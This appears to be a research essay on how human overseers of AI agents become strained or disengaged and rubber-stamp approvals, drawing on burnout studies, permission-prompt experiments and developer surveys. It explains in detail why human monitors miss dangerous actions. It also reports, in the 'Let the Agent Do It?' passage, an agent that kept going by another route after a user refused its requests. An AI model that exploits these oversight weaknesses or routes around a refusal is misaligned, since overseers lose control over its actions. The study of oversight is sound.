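According to step 4 of the argument, an overseer in this position either suffers strain or withdraws effort. Siegrist's model supports only the claim about strain. As Uniklinik Düsseldorf explains, expectancy-value theory, another psychological account, predicts that people will leave a bad exchange or reduce their effort until it seems less unequal. Siegrist's model instead predicts that the imbalance persists when workers have nowhere else to go, hope for promotion or are overcommitted.

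Both predictions could hold for different overseers, or for different parts of one overseer's job. A warehouse worker who slows down is soon noticed, so he may have to keep working hard even if the reward is poor. An overseer has to keep approving requests, but she can examine each one less closely without anyone noticing. Withdrawing effort therefore carries unusually little risk for her, and even someone who badly needs the job could do it, though this too is an inference.

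Experiments in other jobs reasonably support the withdrawal prediction. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) paid some teams of Indian manufacturing workers equal wages and others unequal wages for a month. Where workers could not easily see how productive their colleagues were, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. *Fair Wages and Effort Provision* describes a field experiment in which a higher hourly wage improved performance among workers who had felt underpaid, but not among those who already thought their pay adequate.

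*Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) studied 383 pay disputes between New Jersey cities and their police unions. The arbitrator had to choose either the city's offer or the union's. In the months after a ruling, police solved 12% more crimes by arrest where the union had won than where it had lost. Losses also led to 5.5% more reported crime. People arrested in those cities were less likely to go to prison, perhaps because officers cooperated less with prosecutors. The sums in dispute were small. The cities offered rises of 6.1% on average, and the unions asked for 7.7%. Officers who lost usually still got a rise, but the further the award was below what they had asked for, the more their performance fell.

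The task closest to oversight comes from *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, in which Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs, to mark cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Some workers were told that they were helping cancer researchers, others received no explanation, and a third group was told that their work would be thrown away. Pay was the same for everyone, starting at ten cents for the first image and falling to two cents.

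Workers who knew that nobody would use their work labelled as many images as those who received no explanation, but found about 7% fewer of the cells. They kept up the part of the job that earned money and did the rest less carefully. An overseer whose employer counts approvals might do the same. The effect was modest, though, and the job lasted minutes rather than years. The groups may also have differed slightly, because 72% of people told that their work would be discarded labelled at least one image, compared with 76% of those told nothing about its purpose.

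None of these workers had to find rare errors, and none expected blame for missing one. Fear of blame could keep a poorly rewarded overseer attentive, as accountability sometimes did in the flight simulators. The strength of this effect probably depends on how likely blame seems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful. This explanation doesn't require the overseer to feel unfairly treated, since a well-paid, much-admired overseer could make the same calculation.

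Self-interest explains the New Jersey results less well. The arbitrator had already settled the officers' pay, so making fewer arrests could not change it. The officers also responded to the size of a raise they had asked for and never received, which suggests that disappointment affected their work as well as any calculation about what effort would earn them.

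## Strain among overseers and what it does to their performance

According to step 4 of the argument, overseers who keep trying instead of withdrawing effort will experience strain. No study appears to have followed people who oversee AI agents for a living and measured their health, authority and the errors they let through. The closest evidence comes from office workers, software developers, radiologists and loan officers who work with AI, and only some of them can approve, correct or stop what it does.

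### Mental fatigue from working with AI

In March 2026, Boston Consulting Group and researchers at the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), they asked AI users a single yes-or-no question about whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Fourteen percent said yes. The researchers call this "brain fry", and participants described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

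BCG's question combined using AI with overseeing it, so this 14% is not a rate of strain among overseers. Use and oversight can tire people in different ways. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on software engineering, separates the burden of assuring the quality of AI-generated work from the mental effort of evaluating, filtering and re-prompting until the output is good enough. A marketing writer tired from repeated prompting and an overseer tired from repeated approvals could both answer yes. Respondents could also answer yes after a single bad afternoon, and because the question named AI as the cause, every yes attributed the strain to AI.

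Surveyed workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose use required little, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). But Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and her example of low oversight is an AI agent completing administrative tasks. Reading a text is naturally more tiring than leaving an agent unchecked, so the result supports the claim that checking AI work is demanding but doesn't show how tiring it is to oversee agents. Axios does include people who oversee several agents among those most at risk. However, the departments with the most brain fry were marketing (25.9%) and human resources (19.3%), according to *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (UNLEASH, 2026). Software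 developers probably oversee agents more than either group does, so agent oversight is unlikely to be the main cause.

A January 2026 paper in *Occupational Medicine*, by Lara Shemtob of Imperial College London and two colleagues, one of them from Microsoft, deals with agents directly. British Safety Council's *AI is changing what is expected of humans at work* presents it as "new research", but Shemtob's own account, *Working Well with AI*, calls it an editorial. It contains expert opinion and no new data, so it isn't further evidence that overseers are strained. Shemtob and her colleagues predict that people who now work independently may have to manage several agents. Their main recommendation, quoted in UKTN's *Supervising AI agents could have ‘hidden challenges’ say researchers*, is the sensible one that employers measure the demands of supervising AI and build them into people's roles.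 Otherwise, they expect hidden workloads to cancel out the benefit of automation.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, observing staff, tracking communication channels and holding interviews. *Workforce health, productivity and AI* (Shemtob, 2026) summarises their interim findings. The company did not require anyone to use AI, but tasks felt quicker to start, so employees took on more of them, switched between them more often and worked longer days. Some used AI to attempt work beyond their skills, which left colleagues to review the results and mentor them. The demands of oversight can therefore fall on people who never chose to use the AI. The study covered only one firm and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the increase in workload would have happened without AI.

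### Radiologists who use AI

The largest study of burnout and AI use predates today's agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists at hospitals across mainland China between May and October 2023, with a response rate of 89%. The AI helped interpret images and took no actions of its own. Liu and colleagues measured burnout with a standard 22-item questionnaire and counted radiologists as burned out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or depersonalisation, a detached attitude towards the people they serve.

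Among radiologists who regularly or consistently used AI, 42.9% were burned out, compared with 37.3% of the others. The AI users also worked longer hours (a median of 45 a week against 40) and read more images (131 a day against 100). After Liu and colleagues weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the burnout rates were 40.9% and 38.6%. The weighted AI group still read slightly more images (120 a day against 112), so workload may account for part of the remaining gap. Compared with radiologists who seldom or never used AI, regular users had 17% higher odds of burnout and consistent users had 39% higher odds. This pattern could arise if AI caused burnout, but also if exhausted radiologists turned to AI for help, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge their survey cannot rule out.

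Consistent AI use was more strongly associated with burnout among radiologists with little acceptance of AI (2.5 times the odds) than among those who accepted it (1.3 times). Radiologists who disliked AI but used it consistently may have had no choice, in which case the finding is partly about control. This is an inference, because the survey had no question about whether radiologists could refuse to use AI.

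A second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, covered radiologists and technologists in 68 public hospitals and found the opposite pattern. Radiologists who had used AI longer were less burned out. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, suggest that the two groups may have differed in how long they had used AI, which might be tiring at first and helpful once people are used to it. Alternatively, those who found AI exhausting may have stopped using it, leaving the contented ones as long-term users. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is too limited and contradictory to say whether AI increases or reduces burnout among radiologists.

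### Work that AI takes away

There is also good evidence that AI can make work easier. Axios reports that brain fry is less of a problem when AI replaces routine or repetitive tasks. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the BCG researchers, told UNLEASH that AI reduced burnout in many cases. She defines burnout as emotional and physical exhaustion from work, and distinguishes it from the mental overload of brain fry. If she is right, an employer who looks only for burnout could miss overseers who are making more decisions than they can handle.

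Doctors seem to benefit from software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* cites a meta-analysis that linked such software to lower cognitive workload (moderate certainty) and less burnout (low certainty). Like the social workers' transcripts, these notes are unusually easy to check.

Automation brought similar relief before the current generation of AI. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues of 18 experiments, in which automating redundant work improved performance and reduced workload as long as the system worked properly. It also describes interviews by Fréour and colleagues at an organisation that was digitalising its work. Employees there kept their autonomy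 when technology took over repetitive tasks, and they had more time for work they considered valuable.

In radiology, the savings from AI are less certain than forecasts suggest. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that AI could cut the workload of cancer screening by 40% to 90%. Parikh and Lexa describe a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a reduction, but the reviewers found no significant saving when they pooled 12 comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

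AI's effect on workload also depends on the type of case. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, AI could shorten the time radiologists spent on normal scans and lengthen the time they spent on abnormal ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 normal scans at two minutes each and 20 abnormal ones at eight minutes each, which takes 320 minutes. If AI handles all the normal scans, her work falls to 160 minutes. If her hospital then fills the time with 20 more abnormal scans, she works as long as before but makes twice as many difficult decisions. The same could happen to an overseer whose agents handle the routine cases and send her only the doubtful ones, so whether AI lightens her job depends largely on what her employer does with the time it saves.

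### When demands exhaust and missing resources alienate

Much of the recent research uses the job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues introduced in 2001. Demands are aspects of work that require sustained effort, and resources are aspects that help people reach their goals, cope with demands or develop. Resources include support, varied tasks and training as well as control. In the model, excessive demands lead mainly to exhaustion and a lack of resources leads mainly to disengagement, which are the two parts of burnout. The model therefore covers both outcomes in step 4, and it implies that an overseer can disengage without first becoming exhausted.

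The radiologists' results fit the exhaustion route fairly well, although Liu and colleagues do not interpret them this way. AI use was associated with more emotional exhaustion, but with more depersonalisation only among the most frequent users. In the weighted groups, 77.9% of AI users and 78.0% of the others said they had autonomy, so if AI use did cause the extra exhaustion, a loss of autonomy is unlikely to be the reason.

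Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025), in *From Gains to Strains*, applied the model to 442 software developers recruited largely through open-source communities. They asked about demands (workload and pressure to use AI) and resources (training and autonomy). One autonomy question was whether developers had enough authority for their responsibilities, which is close to the central question about overseers. Developers whose demands were one standard deviation higher scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher on burnout, and those whose resources were one standard deviation higher scored about 0.36 lower. Autonomy mattered more than training.

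This is the most direct support for the theory among people who work with AI, but the link between demands and burnout is partly built into the questions. One workload question was whether developers often had more work than they could do well, and one of the four burnout questions was whether their workload was manageable. The analysis also added up the effects of demands and resources, so it cannot show whether autonomy makes demands less harmful. A comparison between employers is less favourable to the theory. Developers in larger organisations reported more pressure to use AI and less autonomy but were not significantly more burned out, though their better access to training may have compensated.

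Some developers seemed to describe oversight in their comments. One wrote that "Each code injection is a mini peer-review which breaks my chain of thought". Others complained about reviewing documents that colleagues had generated carelessly, and one had spent longer reviewing a document than its author had spent writing it. Another developer was pleased to hand tedious tasks to agents.

Niehaus and colleagues analysed a 2019 German survey in which 6,153 employees reported how often technology told them what to do, such as which step came next. The technology was not always AI. People who received more instructions from information and communication technology had less freedom to organise their work, set its pace or choose how to do it. Contrary to what was predicted, they did not report more signs of burnout.

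Niehaus and colleagues note that this contradicts Karasek's demand-control model, among others. The contradiction is milder than it looks, because these employees also reported slightly less multitasking, and Karasek predicted only average strain in passive jobs, which combine low control with modest demands. Niehaus and colleagues also excluded anyone who had been off sick for 200 days or more in the past year, some of whom may have been the worst affected. More importantly, these employees were following a machine's instructions, which is different from being held responsible for what the machine does.

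### Answering for decisions the AI made

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) come closer to that situation in *From Tool to Agent*. They interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each and asked them to demonstrate the AI systems they used. They then compared who made the important decisions with who had to justify them.

Six doctors used systems that suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies. The doctors made the final decision and answered for it, so they mainly wanted help checking the system's output. They wanted to know when it might be unreliable and what other possibilities it had evaluated. Experts wanted brief signals, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from. Five bank employees told customers whether an automated system had approved or refused their loans. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it", one said. Two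 others described customers whose bankruptcies resulted from medical costs or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had little opportunity to add it. The remaining five worked in management or under automated scheduling, where they were expected to follow the system's output. A recruiting director said that, once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

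Lee and colleagues call the bank employees' position an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that people remain answerable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the AI. This is step 3's combination of accountability and little latitude, observed in real workplaces. The loan officers are not overseers in the strict sense, because they could not approve or stop anything, but an overseer without real authority would be in much the same position. The interviews show what such workers want and what frustrates them, but Lee and colleagues did not measure strain, so the interviews do not show that these workers are more strained than the doctors. Each arrangement also came from a different field, so some of the differences between them may reflect differences between hospitals and banks.

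Radiologists increasingly face a similar pressure to justify disagreeing with AI. Parikh and Lexa cite evidence that people see a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they rejected an AI finding, which slows them down and, according to Parikh and Lexa, causes resentment. In a survey of European radiologists, 41% expected to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

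The studies differ in what they can contribute to the theory, because few of them measured the conditions it concerns.

| Study | Strain | Control | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG survey, as reported by Axios and Rogelberg | Fatigue, effort and overload | None reported | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Standard burnout questionnaire | Autonomy, and whether their opinions counted | None |
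| Feng and colleagues | Four questions on burnout | Influence, authority and decisions | Only whether appraisals depended on using AI well |
| Niehaus and colleagues | Signs of burnout | Freedom over method, pace and amount of work | None |
| Lee and colleagues | None | Interviews about who decided | Interviews about who had to explain |

Feng and colleagues come closest to covering all three, but an appraisal that rewards effective use of AI is different from blame for what the AI does. Nobody has yet shown that answering for an AI's decisions without control over them causes strain.

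### Do strained people make more mistakes?

Parikh and Lexa cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Hodkinson and colleagues that linked burnout among physicians to twice as many patient-safety incidents. Burned-out physicians were also more than three times as likely to want to leave their jobs. UNLEASH reports that in the BCG survey, people with brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue than those without it, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. The errors were in their work generally, and neither result measures how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

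Suppose burnout doubles the number of incidents a person is involved in. Among the weighted groups of radiologists, 40.9% of AI users and 38.6% of non-users were burned out. If someone who is not burned out has one incident in a given period, AI users would average 1.409 incidents and non-users 1.386, a difference of 1.7%. An oversight job bad enough to raise burnout from 40% to 60% would increase incidents by about 14%. That would matter in a hospital or a bank, but it is far smaller than the effect of having time to check only 40% of requests.

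Workload can also cause errors directly, even in people who feel well. Parikh and Lexa cite several studies that found radiologists need limits on their workload to reduce medical errors. Any comparison between strained and unstrained overseers has to account for workload, because the strained ones will often have the longest queues.

Lost skill is another possible cause. Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is to take over when it fails. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking on which oversight depends, and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. They propose this as an explanation for poor oversight of agents but do not test it. If it is correct, an overseer could get worse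 at her job every year even if she feels rested and enjoys the work.

### Separating cause from effect

Strain and mistakes could go together because mistakes cause strain. Harming a patient may leave a doctor exhausted and depressed. An office worker who sent a client the wrong figures may later decide that she had brain fry that week. Researchers call this reverse causation, and a survey that measures strain and mistakes at the same time cannot detect it.

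Shared-method bias arises when the same person supplies both measurements, as in the research on job strain, because her mood can affect both. If people's answers about control and exhaustion each owed 30% of their variation to mood, the two sets of answers would have a correlation of −0.30 even if control had no effect on exhaustion. That is not much weaker than the link Feng and colleagues found between resources and burnout.

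Longitudinal studies deal with reverse causation by measuring both things at least twice:

mistakes₂ = a + b·mistakes₁ + c·strain₁

strain₂ = d + e·strain₁ + f·mistakes₁

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the first and second measurements. If c is positive, people who were more strained at the start later made more mistakes than their earlier record would predict. If f is positive, people who made more mistakes at the start later became more strained than their earlier strain would predict. Both can be positive, in which case an overseer's strain and mistakes may keep increasing each other.

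Two overseers might each miss four harmful actions in January, although one is much more strained than the other. If the strained overseer misses seven in June and her colleague still misses four, their January mistakes cannot explain the difference. But strain may not be the cause either, if the strained overseer's manager gave her three more agents in February. Researchers would need to record such changes, and they would learn more by comparing each person's strain with her own usual level, since some people are always more anxious than others. They should also count mistakes from records instead of asking overseers to remember them, which removes the shared-method problem.

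The surveys by BCG, Liu and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all measured people only once, and Feng and colleagues say that their results describe associations, not causes. The earlier longitudinal research on ordinary jobs gives reasonable grounds to believe that working conditions affect later strain, so step 4 is plausible for overseers with heavy demands. The evidence that a lack of control adds to their strain is weaker, and the evidence on accountability is weaker still.

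The link in step 5 from strain to poor oversight is also plausible, but its effect appears modest in the available figures. If oversight often fails badly, the main causes are more likely to be lack of time, lost skill and withdrawn effort than exhaustion alone.

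## Disengagement and rubber-stamping: how oversight quality falls and how to measure it

Disengagement is the withdrawal of attention and effort from a task that a person still formally performs. It is harder to notice than exhaustion, which may show in complaints or sick leave, because the approval log looks the same as before. Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. The two often occur together, but not always. The developer who read every line of a feature in Go, a language he barely knew, was engaged, but he could hardly have found a reason to refuse it.

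### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10, for an approval rate of 99.0%. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous actions and refuses nothing else has an approval rate of about 99.9%, and few managers would notice the difference. A third reviewer, who refuses 30 actions at random, has an approval rate of 97% and looks like the strictest of the three, but on average she catches only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous actions.

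In general:

approval rate = 1 − [p·c + (1 − p)·f]

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of harmless actions she refuses. If 1% of actions are harmful, raising c from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point. Raising f by one percentage point lowers it by almost as much. The Polish job-centre clerks' override rate of less than 1% was hard to interpret for the same reason.

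### Better measures

To measure oversight quality, an employer needs some cases in which the right answer is known, which it can create by planting errors among the real requests. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend doing this and also tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they override the agent. Each measure can mislead when used alone.

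| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful actions refused ÷ all harmful actions | Someone who refuses everything scores 100% |
| False refusal rate | Harmless actions refused ÷ all harmless actions | Someone who approves everything scores 0% |
| Override accuracy | Correct refusals ÷ all refusals | Someone who refuses only one obvious case scores 100% |
| Time per item | Time from opening a request to deciding | An open window is not proof of reading |

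Override accuracy is the measure most likely to rate a worse reviewer above a better one. In the example above, the reviewer who misses most of the dangerous actions has perfect override accuracy because she never refuses a harmless one. A colleague who catches all 10 dangerous actions but wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones makes about 30 refusals, so his override accuracy is only about a third.

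An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why the catch rate and the false refusal rate should be considered together. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asked to send it to the auditor. The recipient was approved and the file name was unremarkable, so nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

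People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43% among those who saw the exact details of the action, 33% among those who also saw the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps, and 24% among those who saw the same facts arranged to show the combined result. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the fullest display, so some of the improvement could have come from people becoming more willing to refuse any request.

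Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It distinguishes how well a person can tell harmful cases from harmless ones from how readily she refuses when unsure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI as a task of this kind. The usual measure of the ability to tell cases apart is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

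The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who refuses harmful and harmless actions at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. Calculated from the group totals, d′ was about 1.26 with the conventional prompt and 1.77 with the fullest display. People with more information were better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, and also more willing to refuse.

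The overseers also worked harder. Their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and their ratings on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 43. Their oversight improved even as the task became more demanding, so demanding work does not always mean poor oversight. At the same rates, overseers reviewing 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, would catch about three more harmful requests and refuse 58 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful request does.

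An overseer's confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the checks missed (39%). In 79% of the tasks where participants missed one too, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5.

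Time on task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of that gap may be time spent fixing the defect. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who monitors keystrokes to judge diligence could therefore reward the wrong people.

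### Testers who approved a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a much larger test of the catch rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

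Of the testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue within the session can account for only a small share of the misses, though it seems to explain the drop. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have caught it, and 874 would still have approved it, compared with the actual 910.

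The comparison between early and late prompts also involves different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate d′ for them. The company was also explaining its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that human review works badly.

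The larger problem for the theory of job stress is that the study varied neither authority nor accountability. The testers could refuse with a click, so a lack of formal authority cannot explain the result. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. The study shows that people with a real power to refuse can fail to use it, but not how a developer would behave if the files were hers or if her manager would ask her about the decision.

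People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending roughly eight seconds on each decision.

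The higher catch rate could be because excessive actions made up more than a third of the day. The actions were also described in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. But "catching" meant something different here, because participants could want an action that counted as excessive. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, and some of them may have been glad it did. The 12 who let it read recent bank transactions more clearly allowed too much. An employer who plants errors has to choose unmistakable ones, or the catch rate will partly measure disagreement about the rules.

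Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The 97% approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users let through, but the contrast with plans suggests that the same users don't approve everything out of habit. A larger share of plans than of commands probably deserves rejection, because a user may reject a safe plan when she wants something else. Plans are also written to be read, and rejecting one can redirect an hour of work, whereas refusing one command among hundreds changes little.

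### What developers do with permission prompts at work

Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

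This distinction matters because an agent can do harm that never appears in the code. It may read a file of passwords or delete a folder and still produce a flawless program. The form of the request may partly explain the difference in care. Developers review code as a comparison between old and new versions, which they can study and return to, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and requires them to predict what a command will do. Developers who inspected such comparisons were somewhat less likely to approve destructive commands without reading them.

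Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions unread, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unread approvals for six of the seven kinds of action. Warnings alone therefore seem unlikely to help much, though people who approve more actions unread may simply be more likely to run into problems.

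The survey is consistent with the earlier finding that AI can reduce a job's overall workload while making parts of it harder. Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of the developers, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would have taken too long. 46% feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own.

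Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding were slightly more likely to approve code they did not understand (a correlation of 0.22). This is one of the few measured links between the demands of overseeing agents and poor oversight, but it is weak and based on self-reports from a single point in time. Wu and colleagues leave the direction of causation open. They also note that approving an action without reading it can be reasonable when the action is familiar and low-risk.

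In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked more directly how people respond to permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left before a deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything".

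About 77% of the same people checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines and should not be taken as a sign that the user wants the agent to have permission. One interviewee's experience is closer to a loss of authority. After he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and he could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit he had set. Someone who concludes from this that refusing makes no difference has less reason to read the next prompt.

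Even a careful reader cannot properly assess some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the person who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often either problem occurs.

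Unread approvals can also be interpreted more favourably. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the source of the earlier finding that experienced users rely more on automatic approval. It also found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

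That is plausible, and a sensible way to use limited attention. But 9% is still a small share, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Such interruptions help users get the work done, but they don't necessarily catch dangerous actions. An experienced user might notice at once that the agent has misunderstood the task and still miss a command that exposes a password. Planting errors in automatically approved sessions would test whether experienced users catch dangerous actions.

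### Four explanations for missed errors

The five-step argument relies on strain as the explanation, meaning that an exhausted or worried overseer pays less attention or thinks less clearly. If so, catch rates should fall as exhaustion builds up over weeks and recover after proper rest. More authority should also help by reducing strain, even if the requests, the time and the information stay the same. None of the experiments above tested this. The testers failed early in their sessions, which suggests that strain from the task was not the main cause there, although some may have arrived tired.

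Automation bias could produce the same errors in people who feel well. The students in the flight-simulator experiment missed many events because their automated aid did not flag them. An agent's request to run a command can have a similar effect, because it implies that the command is a sensible next step. Checks that passed may have reassured Dissanayake's participants, as the lack of alerts reassured the students. If so, giving overseers more authority would not reduce these errors, and more time would help only if they used it to look for evidence themselves. Seeing the agent fail should make them more careful.

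The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows a hint of that effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. If the pattern is real, a single success was enough to make people trust the agent again. But the numbers are small, and across the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before.

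People may also miss errors because errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. Earlier research found the same pattern in radiology and airport baggage screening.

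This bias is partly sensible. The students knew what share of the cells was cancerous, and when nine cells in ten are harmless, calling a doubtful one harmless will usually be right. The bias becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Adding reviewers may not solve it. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. Each student missed slightly more than half of the cancerous cells, so combining their answers made a miss more likely. An employer who requires a second signature could have the same problem if both reviewers expect every request to be harmless.

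*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, summarises older research on humans, which found that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and as the monitoring period lengthens. Psychologists call the decline over time the vigilance decrement. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in a 2008 review that monitoring is stressful and requires hard mental work, although it was once commonly thought to be dull but easy.

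This conclusion supports the suspicion that the man who watches an agent handle refunds has a more demanding job than Karasek's questionnaire would show. It also makes strain and vigilance hard to separate. If strained overseers miss more errors, their strain may come from a lack of authority or from the monitoring itself. If it comes from the monitoring, an overseer with complete authority would be just as tired by the end of her shift.

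Finally, people may have good reasons to save effort. Suppose reading a command properly takes 30 seconds, one command in 1,000 is harmful, and repairing the damage from a harmful one takes the overseer an hour. Even if reading always revealed the harm, it would save her an average of only 3.6 seconds of repair time per command, so she would be better off not reading. If repairs took 100 hours instead, reading would save an average of six minutes per command and be well worth the time.

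An overseer and her employer may not face the same consequences when she misses a mistake. A mistake that ruins a customer's week may lead only to an awkward meeting for her, so skipping the check can be reasonable for her but bad for everyone else. For the paid testers, a harmful command had almost no consequences. Saving effort also explains why people check deletions more carefully than routine reads. In 12 interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, regular AI users described adjusting their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One knew that he was checking too little and called it "more of a discipline problem".

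Resentment could also lead to the same behaviour, as it seems to have done among the New Jersey police officers. A badly rewarded overseer may put in less effort because she feels cheated, even when she would gain from checking.

The four explanations predict different results if one feature of the job changes and everything else stays the same. These predictions are inferences, and no study has tested them together.

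| Explanation | More authority | More time per request | Harmful actions become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
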